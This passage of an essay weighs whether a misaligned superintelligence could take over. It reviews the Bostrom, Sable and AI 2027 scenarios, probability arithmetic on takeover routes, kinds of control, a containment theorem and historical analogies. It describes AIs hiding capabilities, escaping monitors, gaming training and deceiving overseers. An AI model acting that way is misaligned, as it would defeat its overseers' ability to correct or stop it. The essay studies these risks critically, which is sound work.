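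AI can help even when the backlog grows, because much depends on which ideas get tested. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and one idea in twenty works, so it makes five discoveries a year. If AI triples the number of ideas without making them better, the laboratory still makes five, and the queue grows. If AI picks out ideas of which one in four works, the laboratory makes 25. Perfect selection could raise the total to 100, but no higher. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey had not measured the quality of the waiting hypotheses. So although the survey confirms that experiments have become a bottleneck, we can't tell from it how far better judgement would relieve that bottleneck.

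Untested predictions can also mislead. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures. According to Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, materials scientists who examined the compounds found "mostly junk". Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* concludes that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short". Still, in *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), 98% of the academic users who answered the survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

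### Robots at the bench

If experiments are the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to automate them. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and measure the results, and an AI agent proposes what to try next. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the lab works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt the work until a graduate student logs in to fix the problem.

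The A-Lab's fast results have not always been reliable. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. An automated laboratory can also repeat a mistake a hundred times as fast, so it needs a way to detect misread measurements.

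In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents controlled equipment that grows thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. To try to catch their own mistakes, the agents wrote down their current understanding of the process and tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work. In 18 experiments without human direction, they produced highly crystalline films and found that the best growth occurred between 650 and 690 °C.

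This is direct evidence that AI can propose a physical experiment, carry it out and learn from it. But this falls far short of inventing a technology, because the agents studied one familiar material with equipment that people had built and set up for them. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. These obstacles don't look permanent, but removing them requires building a lot of machinery, which takes time.

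### When intelligence is not the bottleneck

Medicine gives sceptics the most evidence that better science does not automatically change the world. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug, and that faster laboratory research will not change that. The number of new drugs per dollar fell over decades when scientific tools improved enormously.

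One of Teslo's examples is "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for that one patient. The scientists know how to help the next child, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make this difficult. Another example is Adaptimmune, a company that brought two important treatments for rare cancers to market and is struggling to survive because of their development costs. Teslo compares medicine with housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have had better technology for decades.

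The person at the dinner expected AI to become so persuasive that political obstacles would disappear. The persuasion experiments so far give little reason to rely on that. Amodei's better answer is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, but only about 20 to show that it raises the rate from 50% to 90%. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials, although rare or delayed side effects would still take many patients or many years to find.

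Even an excellent medicine has to go through several slow stages. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. A designer who worked infinitely fast would have saved two days. Amodei thinks regulators should have approved such vaccines in about two months, which is still thirty times as long as the design took.

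Drugs found with AI follow the same pattern. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a biological target for a lung-scarring disease and design a molecule against it, using AI for both steps. The company published results from a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in 2025, more than four years after choosing the molecule, and the drug still needed larger trials.

Teslo makes a strong case against the claim that a superintelligence would soon cure most diseases. The case is weaker as a reply to the argument about control, because many of the delays exist to protect patients or follow from political choices. A misaligned AI that wanted a device for its own use would not need a regulator's approval, a health insurer's money or the public's consent. But it would still need materials, equipment and someone or something to do the work, as the makers of baby KJ's treatment did.

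### Slower, but perhaps still ahead

Experiments slow down both humans and AI, so they do not by themselves remove an AI's advantage. Suppose human teams need fifty rounds of experiments to develop a device, and an AI that learns more from each result needs ten. If a round takes two months, the humans finish in just over eight years and the AI in twenty months. Thinking faster helps the AI much less when it has to wait for results, but learning more from each result still saves it more than six years.

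That calculation assumes equal access to laboratories. If people controlled the equipment and allowed the AI only one round a year, the AI would need ten years and the humans would finish first. People start with nearly all the world's laboratories and factories, so the third premise is much more plausible for an AI that they have allowed to run many of them than for one confined to a computer. People have strong reasons to give an AI this access, since the survey suggests that laboratory work is where scientists now need help.

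Physical work also gives people a chance to notice it. The experts GiveWell interviewed thought that sudden progress in molecular manufacturing was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But they had human researchers in mind, and an AI might need fewer failed attempts. It could also do much of the work openly as part of legitimate research, because a new catalyst or a better microscope has many innocent uses. Inspectors might see every experiment and still not understand what the series was leading to.

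Biological and chemical weapons need less industry than nuclear ones, so superior knowledge would be more useful for making them. But in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed and its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than it intended. Among other things, it lacked practical skill, much of which scientists acquire by doing the work. A superintelligence could probably teach more of this skill than any textbook, but it would still need capable workers, suitable equipment and materials whose sale people can restrict, so knowledge alone would probably not be enough. The long trials that delay new medicines would not delay a weapon, so protection would depend more on the companies and governments that control access to materials and equipment.

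## Takeover scenarios that combine these abilities

A misaligned AI that knew how to build a weapon would still need workers, equipment and materials, and at first it could get them only from people. According to the argument's fourth premise, it could get them by combining its abilities in one long plan. It would persuade people to help it and give it access to laboratories, then use its scientific ability to develop tools there that nobody else had. It would plan the steps in a workable order and make the early ones look harmless.

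The order matters because the AI would depend on people for years. An AI that destroyed humanity while people still ran the power stations, chip factories and data centres would soon stop running. In most scenarios, it therefore makes itself useful and avoids open hostility until machines can do that work.

AISafety.info, an online introduction to AI safety, adds hacking, self-copying and making money to the abilities that such a plan could combine. Its example of making money is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously and did nothing that required being human. But Nakamoto seems to have spent almost none of it. An AI that needed laboratories would have to spend its money, which would leave records and bring it into contact with suppliers who might ask questions.

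### Three scenarios

Bostrom's 2014 scenario, the most abstract of the well-known ones, has four phases. In the first, programmers build a "seed" AI that depends on them for improvements. The second begins when the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI. It then improves itself in an intelligence explosion and acquires the other superpowers. In the third, it secretly escapes any confinement and gathers resources, hiding how capable it has become. By the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. It might attack people directly, or they might die as a side effect of its construction projects.

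Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a much more detailed story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic tests its new AI, Sable, by running it on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. A person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts, according to an estimate from the book quoted in AI in Context's comparison of the Sable scenario with its own video version. During the run, Sable starts to think in ways that its monitors don't recognise, and decides to escape. It answers some of the problems in a way that makes Galvanic's next round of training preserve its new aims. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

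Galvanic then releases a smaller version to the public. Some of its copies cooperate to steal the full system and run it where nobody is watching. Sable steals money, hinders rival companies and recruits people, including some who think it is their boyfriend. It puts off making itself much smarter because it can't be sure a smarter successor would share its aims. It still needs human labour, so instead of killing everyone it starts a pandemic and offers to help find cures. The pandemic makes governments and companies desperate, so Sable doesn't have to persuade them to give it computing power and let AI do more and more of the work. Eventually Sable becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people.

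*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes AIs gradually taking over research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Each generation of AIs helps to build the next. OpenBrain's staff discover that one of these AIs, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one of the two endings, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems. In the other, it keeps using Agent-4 because it fears a Chinese competitor, and officials come to rely on the AI's excellent advice. American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace agreement that secretly serves their own aims. Robots take over the economy, and by 2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone.

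| Assumption | Bostrom | The Sable story | *AI 2027*, worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The AI hides its abilities until it can win | A hidden copy operates for years | People find evidence of misalignment and carry on |
| Speed | Self-improvement may take only days | One sixteen-hour run, then years of slow expansion | A few years of accelerating research |
| Rivals | None close enough to matter | No other AI is as capable | A Chinese project is close behind |
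| Human response | Too late to matter | Some precautions, but warnings missed | Competition overrides caution |

Superhuman deception matters most in Bostrom's version and least in *AI 2027*, where the AI gains much of its power because people have commercial and military reasons to use it. The takeover ending of *AI 2027* depends heavily on people continuing to race after they have seen evidence that the AI is misaligned.

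### Would people be so passive?

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) finds Sable's human opponents implausibly passive. Their world has no meaningful AI regulation. Hundreds of companies adopt Sable without testing it properly, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus also identifies points in the plot where people could have stopped Sable. Galvanic could have reacted when Sable began to think in a language its monitors couldn't interpret, or protected the system better against theft. Cheap AI monitors could have checked Sable's messages for signs of malice.

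In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted to give Sable a challenge, and that the outcome depends on the most reckless company anyway. In another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they predict that real companies will make more and stupider blunders than Galvanic. They point out that people once gave assurances that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. But they call Galvanic's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", because a company willing to stop at the first few warnings would have survived.

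This is a good reply to the charge that Galvanic is unrealistic, but a weaker one to Kraus's point about everyone else, since one company's carelessness does not explain why the whole world would misread a plague for years. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, who also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments do respond. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They present this delay as a recommendation rather than a forecast, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for.

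### Rivals and speed

Alexander objects to a different part of the Sable story in his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable becomes far more capable than other AIs through a fictional technique that makes it smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander complains that this technique happens to justify exactly the sudden jump that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate researchers don't. Without it, many competing AIs might improve gradually over several years.

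Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* by comparing AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.02, the reaction explodes. After a hundred rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to 13% of its original size and the second has grown sevenfold. Two AIs with similar test scores might differ as much in what they can achieve. The analogy shows how a small difference could matter, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is only their best guess. They add that the ending would be the same if several AIs carried out the plan together.

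Kraus doubts that last claim. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them would have reasons to stop any one agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. That would answer Kraus's objection only if most of the agents were misaligned and preferred bargaining with one another to bargaining with the people who own their hardware.

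*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) revises the assumption about rivals in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It puts two strong American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies were close to the lead by 2026. Such close competitors can expose one another's mistakes, but they also have less time to pause over a warning.

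A takeover could also be slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they slowed Sable's expansion so that readers could follow it, and that Sable could plausibly have leapt straight to superintelligence. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an even slower possibility, in which an AI that doesn't age waits until people depend on it completely. Waiting would make the AI harder to detect, but it would also be risky because companies replace their models often. After twenty years, a more capable successor with different goals might already have made the AI's plan hopeless.

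### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard the Sable story as a prediction. In the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that each choice in a story can seem plausible while the whole path is very unlikely. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. *Why did you pick this setup?* sketches three other openings. In one, AIs suddenly become much better at learning from experience. In another, progress stalls for years before someone finds a better method. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it appears until the AIs can push humanity aside if they coordinate.

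Their main argument that no scenario is necessary is an analogy with chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* argues that an ordinary player cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, without being at least as good as it is, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win. If Stockfish has three winning moves to choose from at each of its forty turns, it could play the game in 3^40 ways, or about 12 quintillion. Any one of those games is extremely unlikely, but Stockfish wins all of them.

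We can't dismiss the danger of an AI takeover just because the people who warn of it can't say exactly how the AI would win. A peasant in 1400 who couldn't explain how a cannon worked would still have been right to fear an army that had one. But to be confident that the AI would win, we would need some of the other things that make Stockfish's victories at chess predictable. Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, knows all the rules, and has a record of beating people.

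In a conflict with a misaligned AI, people would start with most of the resources. The handicap games against Leela showed that an extra piece can offset an enormous difference in skill, depending on who has it and how long they have to think. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses chess to show both the power of superior skill and its limits. Its author would bet their life savings on the engine AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, with a whole day for each move, yet concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". The chess argument therefore supports the claim that the AI will win if its advantage in ability outweighs its disadvantage in resources. Chess players have measured over thousands of games how much skill makes up for missing pieces, but nobody knows even roughly how much ability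 would make up for fewer resources in a struggle over the world.

Gaps in scientific knowledge could hurt either side in a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry could not have planned for weapons that relied on physics they had never heard of, and a superintelligence might likewise find possibilities that we don't know exist. But the modern soldiers would win because of two centuries of accumulated science and industry, not because they were more intelligent, so the comparison shows how powerful better technology is without showing how quickly a better mind could produce it. An AI would also not know everything about how the world works. Stockfish has the complete rules of chess, so it can try out millions of moves by calculation alone. An AI that needed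 an unfamiliar technology would have to test at least part of it in the real world, where people might see it.

AISafety.info says that the chess argument works only where there are enough possible strategies for a better player to find surprisingly effective ones, and that the real world is easily complex enough. That seems right. Such complexity makes surprises likely, but some of them could defeat the AI, because it would also face obstacles it had not foreseen.

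### Many steps and many routes

Sceptics often attack takeover scenarios by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a plan has six steps, such as escaping, hiding, earning money, recruiting helpers, developing a technology and using it. If each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan works with a probability of

0.8^6 = 0.26

or 26%. The 80% is only for illustration, but it shows how a story in which every step looks likely can still be unlikely overall.

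Proponents answer that a superintelligence would have more than one plan. If there are five independent routes, each with a 26% chance, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − 0.26)^5 = 0.78

or 78%. Both calculations are correct, and they lead to opposite impressions of the danger. People who find takeover absurd tend to think about the steps of a single story, and people who find it nearly certain tend to think about the number of possible stories.

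Everything then depends on whether the routes are really independent. Imagine that all five begin with the same step, such as copying the AI to computers that its makers don't control. If that step fails, every route fails with it, and the chance of success falls from 78% to 69%. If the routes share three of their six steps, it falls to 50%, and if they share all six, they are really a single route with a chance of 26%. In general,

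chance of takeover ≤ chance of passing the obstacle that all routes share

however many routes there are. If people could make escape only 5% likely, then a thousand ways to use the freedom afterwards would not raise the AI's chance above 5%.

The AI's chance of success also depends on how often people notice its failures. If it tries the five independent routes one at a time, and each failure has an even chance of leading people to shut it down for good, its overall chance is about 41%. But if it could fail unnoticed and retry each step once, each step would succeed 96% of the time, and a single six-step plan would work 78% of the time.

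In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if governments screened orders for synthetic DNA and secured the internet, a superintelligence would find another channel. They suggest it might found a religion or buy robots to build its own laboratory, but would more probably do something nobody has thought of. They hold that any channel through which an AI can do good is also one through which it can do harm.

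This is a strong reply to anyone who would rely on DNA screening. But screening blocks only one route, near its end, while some obstacles affect every route. The AI must always keep running on physical computers, and on nearly every route it must act for some time without people recognising its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want to rely on a shared obstacle, which is to prevent anyone from building a rogue superintelligence, because they think it can't realistically be stopped afterwards.

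The routes' chances of success are also linked because they all depend on how capable AI becomes, which we don't know. Someone might give each route a 26% chance because they think there is a 26% chance that AI becomes powerful enough for all of them to work, and that otherwise none would. The chance that at least one of five such routes works is then still 26%. Listing more routes therefore shouldn't raise our estimate of the danger much if our main doubt is whether AI will ever be that capable.

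Even so, multiplying the steps' probabilities seldom makes the risk negligible. Alexander remarks that it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare within a decade below 5% to 10%. Six steps at 60% each, for example, give about 5%. To get well below that, a sceptic has to show that at least one step is very unlikely, not just that there are many steps.

### Jet fighters and front men

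One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that takeover stories usually skip the factories, rare materials and skills learned only by doing the work that real projects need. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from its first design to large-scale production, and the newest class of American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic expects even a very capable AI to need years to develop a decisive weapon, and doubts that it could do so in secret. More researchers would not necessarily help, since the number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated.

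A commenter replied that intelligence can partly replace experiments, and that an AI needs only one technology where intelligence can replace them almost entirely. This applies the argument from many routes to inventions, since another technology might work if nanotechnology proves too hard. The commenter also compared a superintelligence to speedrunners, who finish video games much faster than other good players. But speedrunners are fast largely because they have played the same game hundreds of times, so the comparison supports the critic at least as well.

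The critic also doubts that an AI could lead people. Napoleon and Hitler inspired loyalty partly through their physical presence. An AI would have to rely on a human front man, who might turn against it, or on money, which governments can freeze. Even Vladimir Putin, with a state and an army, struggles to impose his will on a neighbouring country. The commenter replies that many people have ruled through someone else, sometimes without any official title, although some lost power when that person stopped listening to them.

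The critic also doubted that anyone would train an AI in social skills, but AI systems now learn from an enormous amount of human conversation and have beaten skilled human persuaders in text chats. The objection about factories is stronger, because physical production still takes time. It applies most to scenarios in which an AI secretly builds its own industry, and much less to *AI 2027*, where people build the robots and factories and put AIs in charge of them.

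### Can anyone test these stories?

A takeover story is hard to refute if it can switch to another route whenever someone blocks the first, and some critics consider this its worst fault. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables instead of a theory that evidence could contradict. All three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they mention that their opponents expect the company's efforts to destroy the world. They ask what the theory predicts about existing AIs, since it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use these AIs every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everybody. To the reply that the AIs may only be pretending, the critics answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may also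 be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

S.K., who answered the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, points out that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. This is a fair defence, but if we should expect friendly behaviour from both safe and dangerous AIs, then it can't count as evidence for either side until AIs are much more powerful.

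Some parts of the scenarios are easier to test. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues compare *AI 2027* with what had happened by then, and estimate that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They judge that the scenario was right about the automation of programming in early 2026, and roughly right that the best Chinese systems would be about six months behind. They had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Their largest error was to overestimate how much public attention AI would get.

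The group has also moved its dates both later and earlier, which suggests that it adjusts its forecasts to the evidence. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 as of January 2026. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought his forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the comparison tests only how fast AI is improving. It can't yet test whether an AI like Agent-4 would deceive its makers and get away with it, because that part of the scenario is still in the future.

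In the Sable story, the AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis on the night it decides to escape. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof produced with Claude, and no takeover followed. Yates reports that the proof has passed several independent checks. This is evidence that an AI can become superhuman at mathematics well before it can outwit a company and the rest of the world, whereas Sable gains the two abilities almost together. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the story was never a prediction. They could also reply that a truly dangerous AI would have hidden the proof, as Sable does. Barnett and colleagues object to this kind of reply because it would treat both a published proof and the absence of one as signs of danger.

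Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through many levels of power between helpless and unstoppable. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. While AIs are at such intermediate levels, people could observe failures and correct them, as they have with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising unfriendly dragons, which will roast you once they mature, however slowly they grow. The analogy is a reply to the claim that slow growth is enough to make AI safe, but not to the claim that slow growth gives people time to learn, unless the young dragons hide their intentions perfectly.

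To stay hidden until it can win, a misaligned AI must be good at judging when to strike as well as at deception. Roughly half of all attempted coups since 1950 have failed, though most of the plotters presumably expected to win. If misaligned AIs make similar mistakes, some will probably try too early and fail visibly. But the first serious attempt might succeed if AIs judge their chances much better than human plotters do.

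## Does superior ability make human control implausible?

Even a misaligned AI that judged its chances well would face people who own the computers it runs on, write the laws and command the police and armed forces. According to the argument's fifth premise, these defences would not make up for the AI's superior ability, even if other AI systems helped the people. Whether this premise is plausible depends partly on what we mean by control, because people can lose one kind of control and keep another.

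### Three kinds of control

Suppose a country lets an AI run its electricity grid. People contain the AI if it cannot affect anything outside the grid. They can correct or stop it if engineers can change how it works, or switch it off and run the grid themselves. They decide its purposes if parliament, rather than the AI, chooses whether cheap power matters more than reliable power. An AI with full internet access is not contained, but people may still be able to switch it off. A contained AI may still pursue an aim nobody chose, because its makers misunderstood what it learned in training.

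Containment depends less on how intelligent the AI is than on what people let in and out. A computer in a sealed metal room with no connections can't send a radio signal, however clever it is, and a careless box may fail against an AI no cleverer than its makers. But a sealed AI is useless until someone hears from it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Even then, twenty answers can pick out one of about a million designs (2^20). A superintelligence could use them to pass on something valuable or harmful, and people who couldn't tell which it was would be taking a risk if they built it.

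To stop an AI, people have to notice a problem, agree on what to do and act in time. A gap in speed matters most here. If the grid's engineers take ten minutes to respond to an alarm, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast has the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to think. An automatic cut-off, which Bostrom calls a tripwire, reacts much faster than people, but only to the warning signs its designers thought of.

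People can often set the goals of someone who knows far more than they do. Patients choose operations they couldn't perform, and clients instruct lawyers who know far more law than they do. This works because patients can usually tell whether the pain has gone, and can ask another doctor. It would work badly if the grid's AI wrote every forecast parliament saw and nobody else could check them. Parliament would keep the legal right to decide, but the AI would in effect decide. That could happen with a fairly small gap in ability, and people might not notice.

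Strict containment is probably the hardest of these to defeat by intelligence alone. It is also the one companies are least likely to accept, because a sealed AI earns them very little.

### Gorillas and child kings

The most popular argument that humans could not control a far more capable AI is an analogy with other apes. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls it the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage, and gorillas now live at our mercy even though the two species share almost 98% of their genes. AISafety.info adds that humans would win a war against all the world's chimpanzees even if chimpanzees were as numerous as humans.

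Humans needed more than intelligence to gain control over the future of gorillas. Our species has had large brains for around 300,000 years, but for nearly all that time people lived in small bands and had no such control. It came with farming, guns and a population that now numbers billions, compared with a few hundred thousand gorillas. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to tools in *AI as Normal Technology*. But gorillas would not have developed those tools even with another million years, so intelligence was still necessary. An AI would also skip one of the slowest steps, accumulating knowledge, because it learns from what people have written down over thousands of years, though it would still have to acquire factories and weapons.

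The main weakness of the analogy is that gorillas never controlled humans. They didn't design us, can't read our plans and don't own our power stations. Their fate is good evidence of what can happen to a less able species that has no control, but weak evidence that people who start with control would lose it.

A child who inherits a throne is closer to our position, because the child has formal authority over far more capable adults. Edward V of England was 12 when he became king in April 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him. He took charge after Mazarin died in 1661.

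Both boys were much less able than the adults around them, and neither could have enforced his rule himself, so the gap in ability does not explain the difference. Louis's mother wanted her son to rule, and anyone trying to replace him would have had to defeat other powerful adults who supported him. People would likewise be much safer if an AI shared their aims, or if others about as capable as the AI were willing to enforce human control.

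### What defeated the Aztecs and the Incas

The Spanish conquests of the Americas are a popular example of a small force defeating an enormous society. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, argues that such a force needs only to capture "a few critical levers of power". Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec emperor let him into the capital as a guest. Cortés conquered it two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

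But the Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside Cortés, and smallpox killed much of the capital's population, including an emperor, before the final siege. Disease had already weakened the Inca Empire, and Pizarro arrived just after a civil war there. The Spaniards also had steel, horses, guns and ships that could bring reinforcements. We have no reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

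The conquests show that a few hundred people can bring down an empire without any advantage in intelligence, which weakens the argument that humanity's numbers would protect it from a superintelligent AI. They are not, however, an example of what superior intelligence can do.

The Spaniards' use of local allies is the part of the comparison that applies best to AI. Countries and companies are at least as divided as the Aztecs' neighbours were, and each might welcome an AI that promised to help it against the others. Disease applies less well, because the Spaniards brought smallpox without meaning to, whereas an AI would have to create a weapon deliberately and would need laboratories and helpers to do it. People today also know more about the possible danger than the Aztecs, who had never heard of Spain. People have been writing about hostile machines for generations and can examine the machines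 they build.

Portugal had similar technology but usually lacked these other advantages. According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, its ships and cannon let it control sea routes and extract favourable terms from states with far larger populations. This brought Portugal a great deal of money and influence, but in Africa and India in the sixteenth century it mostly held forts and ports rather than ruling the interior.

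### Physicists who worked for politicians

Government officials often employ people who know far more than they do. Neither President Truman nor the generals in charge of the Manhattan Project could have checked the physics of the atomic bomb. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using it on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The government used the bomb anyway. It paid the scientists, owned the plants and held the weapons. Nine years later it revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the weapons.

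So officials decided what the project was for, even though they knew far less physics than the scientists. They were much worse at keeping the work secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union and did not confess until 1950.

The case is strong evidence that expertise doesn't automatically bring power. But the physicists were ahead only in physics. They were no better than the politicians at politics, they disagreed with one another, and they couldn't copy themselves. Officials could also test the bomb to find out whether it worked. The argument about superintelligence concerns an AI that is better than people at physics, politics and persuasion all at once, and no employer has had a scientist with all of these advantages.

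### A theorem about harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues argue from mathematics rather than analogy that "total containment" of a superintelligence is impossible, because no method can decide for every program whether running it will harm people.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, you could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The rest of the proof has four steps.

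1. Suppose you had a perfect harm checker, which could look at any program and its input and tell you correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T whose halting behaviour you want to know. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful once T stops.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
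4. By giving the new program to the harm checker, you would therefore find out whether T stops. You could do this for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. To be sure it was safe, people would have to check every program it might run.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular system is uncontrollable. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies extreme risks, points out that engineers don't need to judge every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.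 This reply is less convincing now that AI systems write and run new code for their users, although engineers can still limit what that code can access.

One of the paper's examples supports the critics. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify it for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues report that, for one small size, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 programs stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every remaining case of that size, even though no general method can settle the question for all programs.

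The result also depends on a demanding definition of containment, which requires people to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. If people are willing to block some harmless programs, they can allow only those they can prove safe, and no theorem rules this out. This is hard in practice because nobody can yet define harm precisely for an AI that gives political advice, let alone prove that its advice is harmless.

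Most importantly for control, the theorem does not depend on a gap in ability. It applies equally to a phone app, and a superintelligence could not build a perfect harm checker either. As Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe. An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), claimed that containment as such was impossible. The 2021 version accepts that approximate methods might, at best, reduce the error rate to any level above zero.

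Superior ability matters when an opponent can use it to exploit errors in human safeguards. A checker that misses one harmful program in a million is excellent if programs arrive at random, but an AI that understood the checker could search for a harmful program it would miss.

### Who can afford to fail?

A common argument is that defence is harder than attack. People have to stop every takeover attempt, because a single success by a misaligned AI might be permanent. If defences stop 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of stopping a thousand in a row is about 37%.

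Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare making a superintelligence safe with three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. In computer security, an attacker looks for the rare cases the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can safely test only AIs too weak to kill everyone, so the first test of their methods on a stronger AI will come when failure could be fatal. Kraus, like Barnett and colleagues, doubts that there will be such a clean break between weak and strong AIs.

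The AI may also be unable to afford a failure. If people detect an attempted takeover, they could shut the AI down and search for any copies. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of leading people to stop the AI for good, and otherwise changes nothing. If the AI keeps trying, then

chance that it eventually succeeds = s / (s + d)

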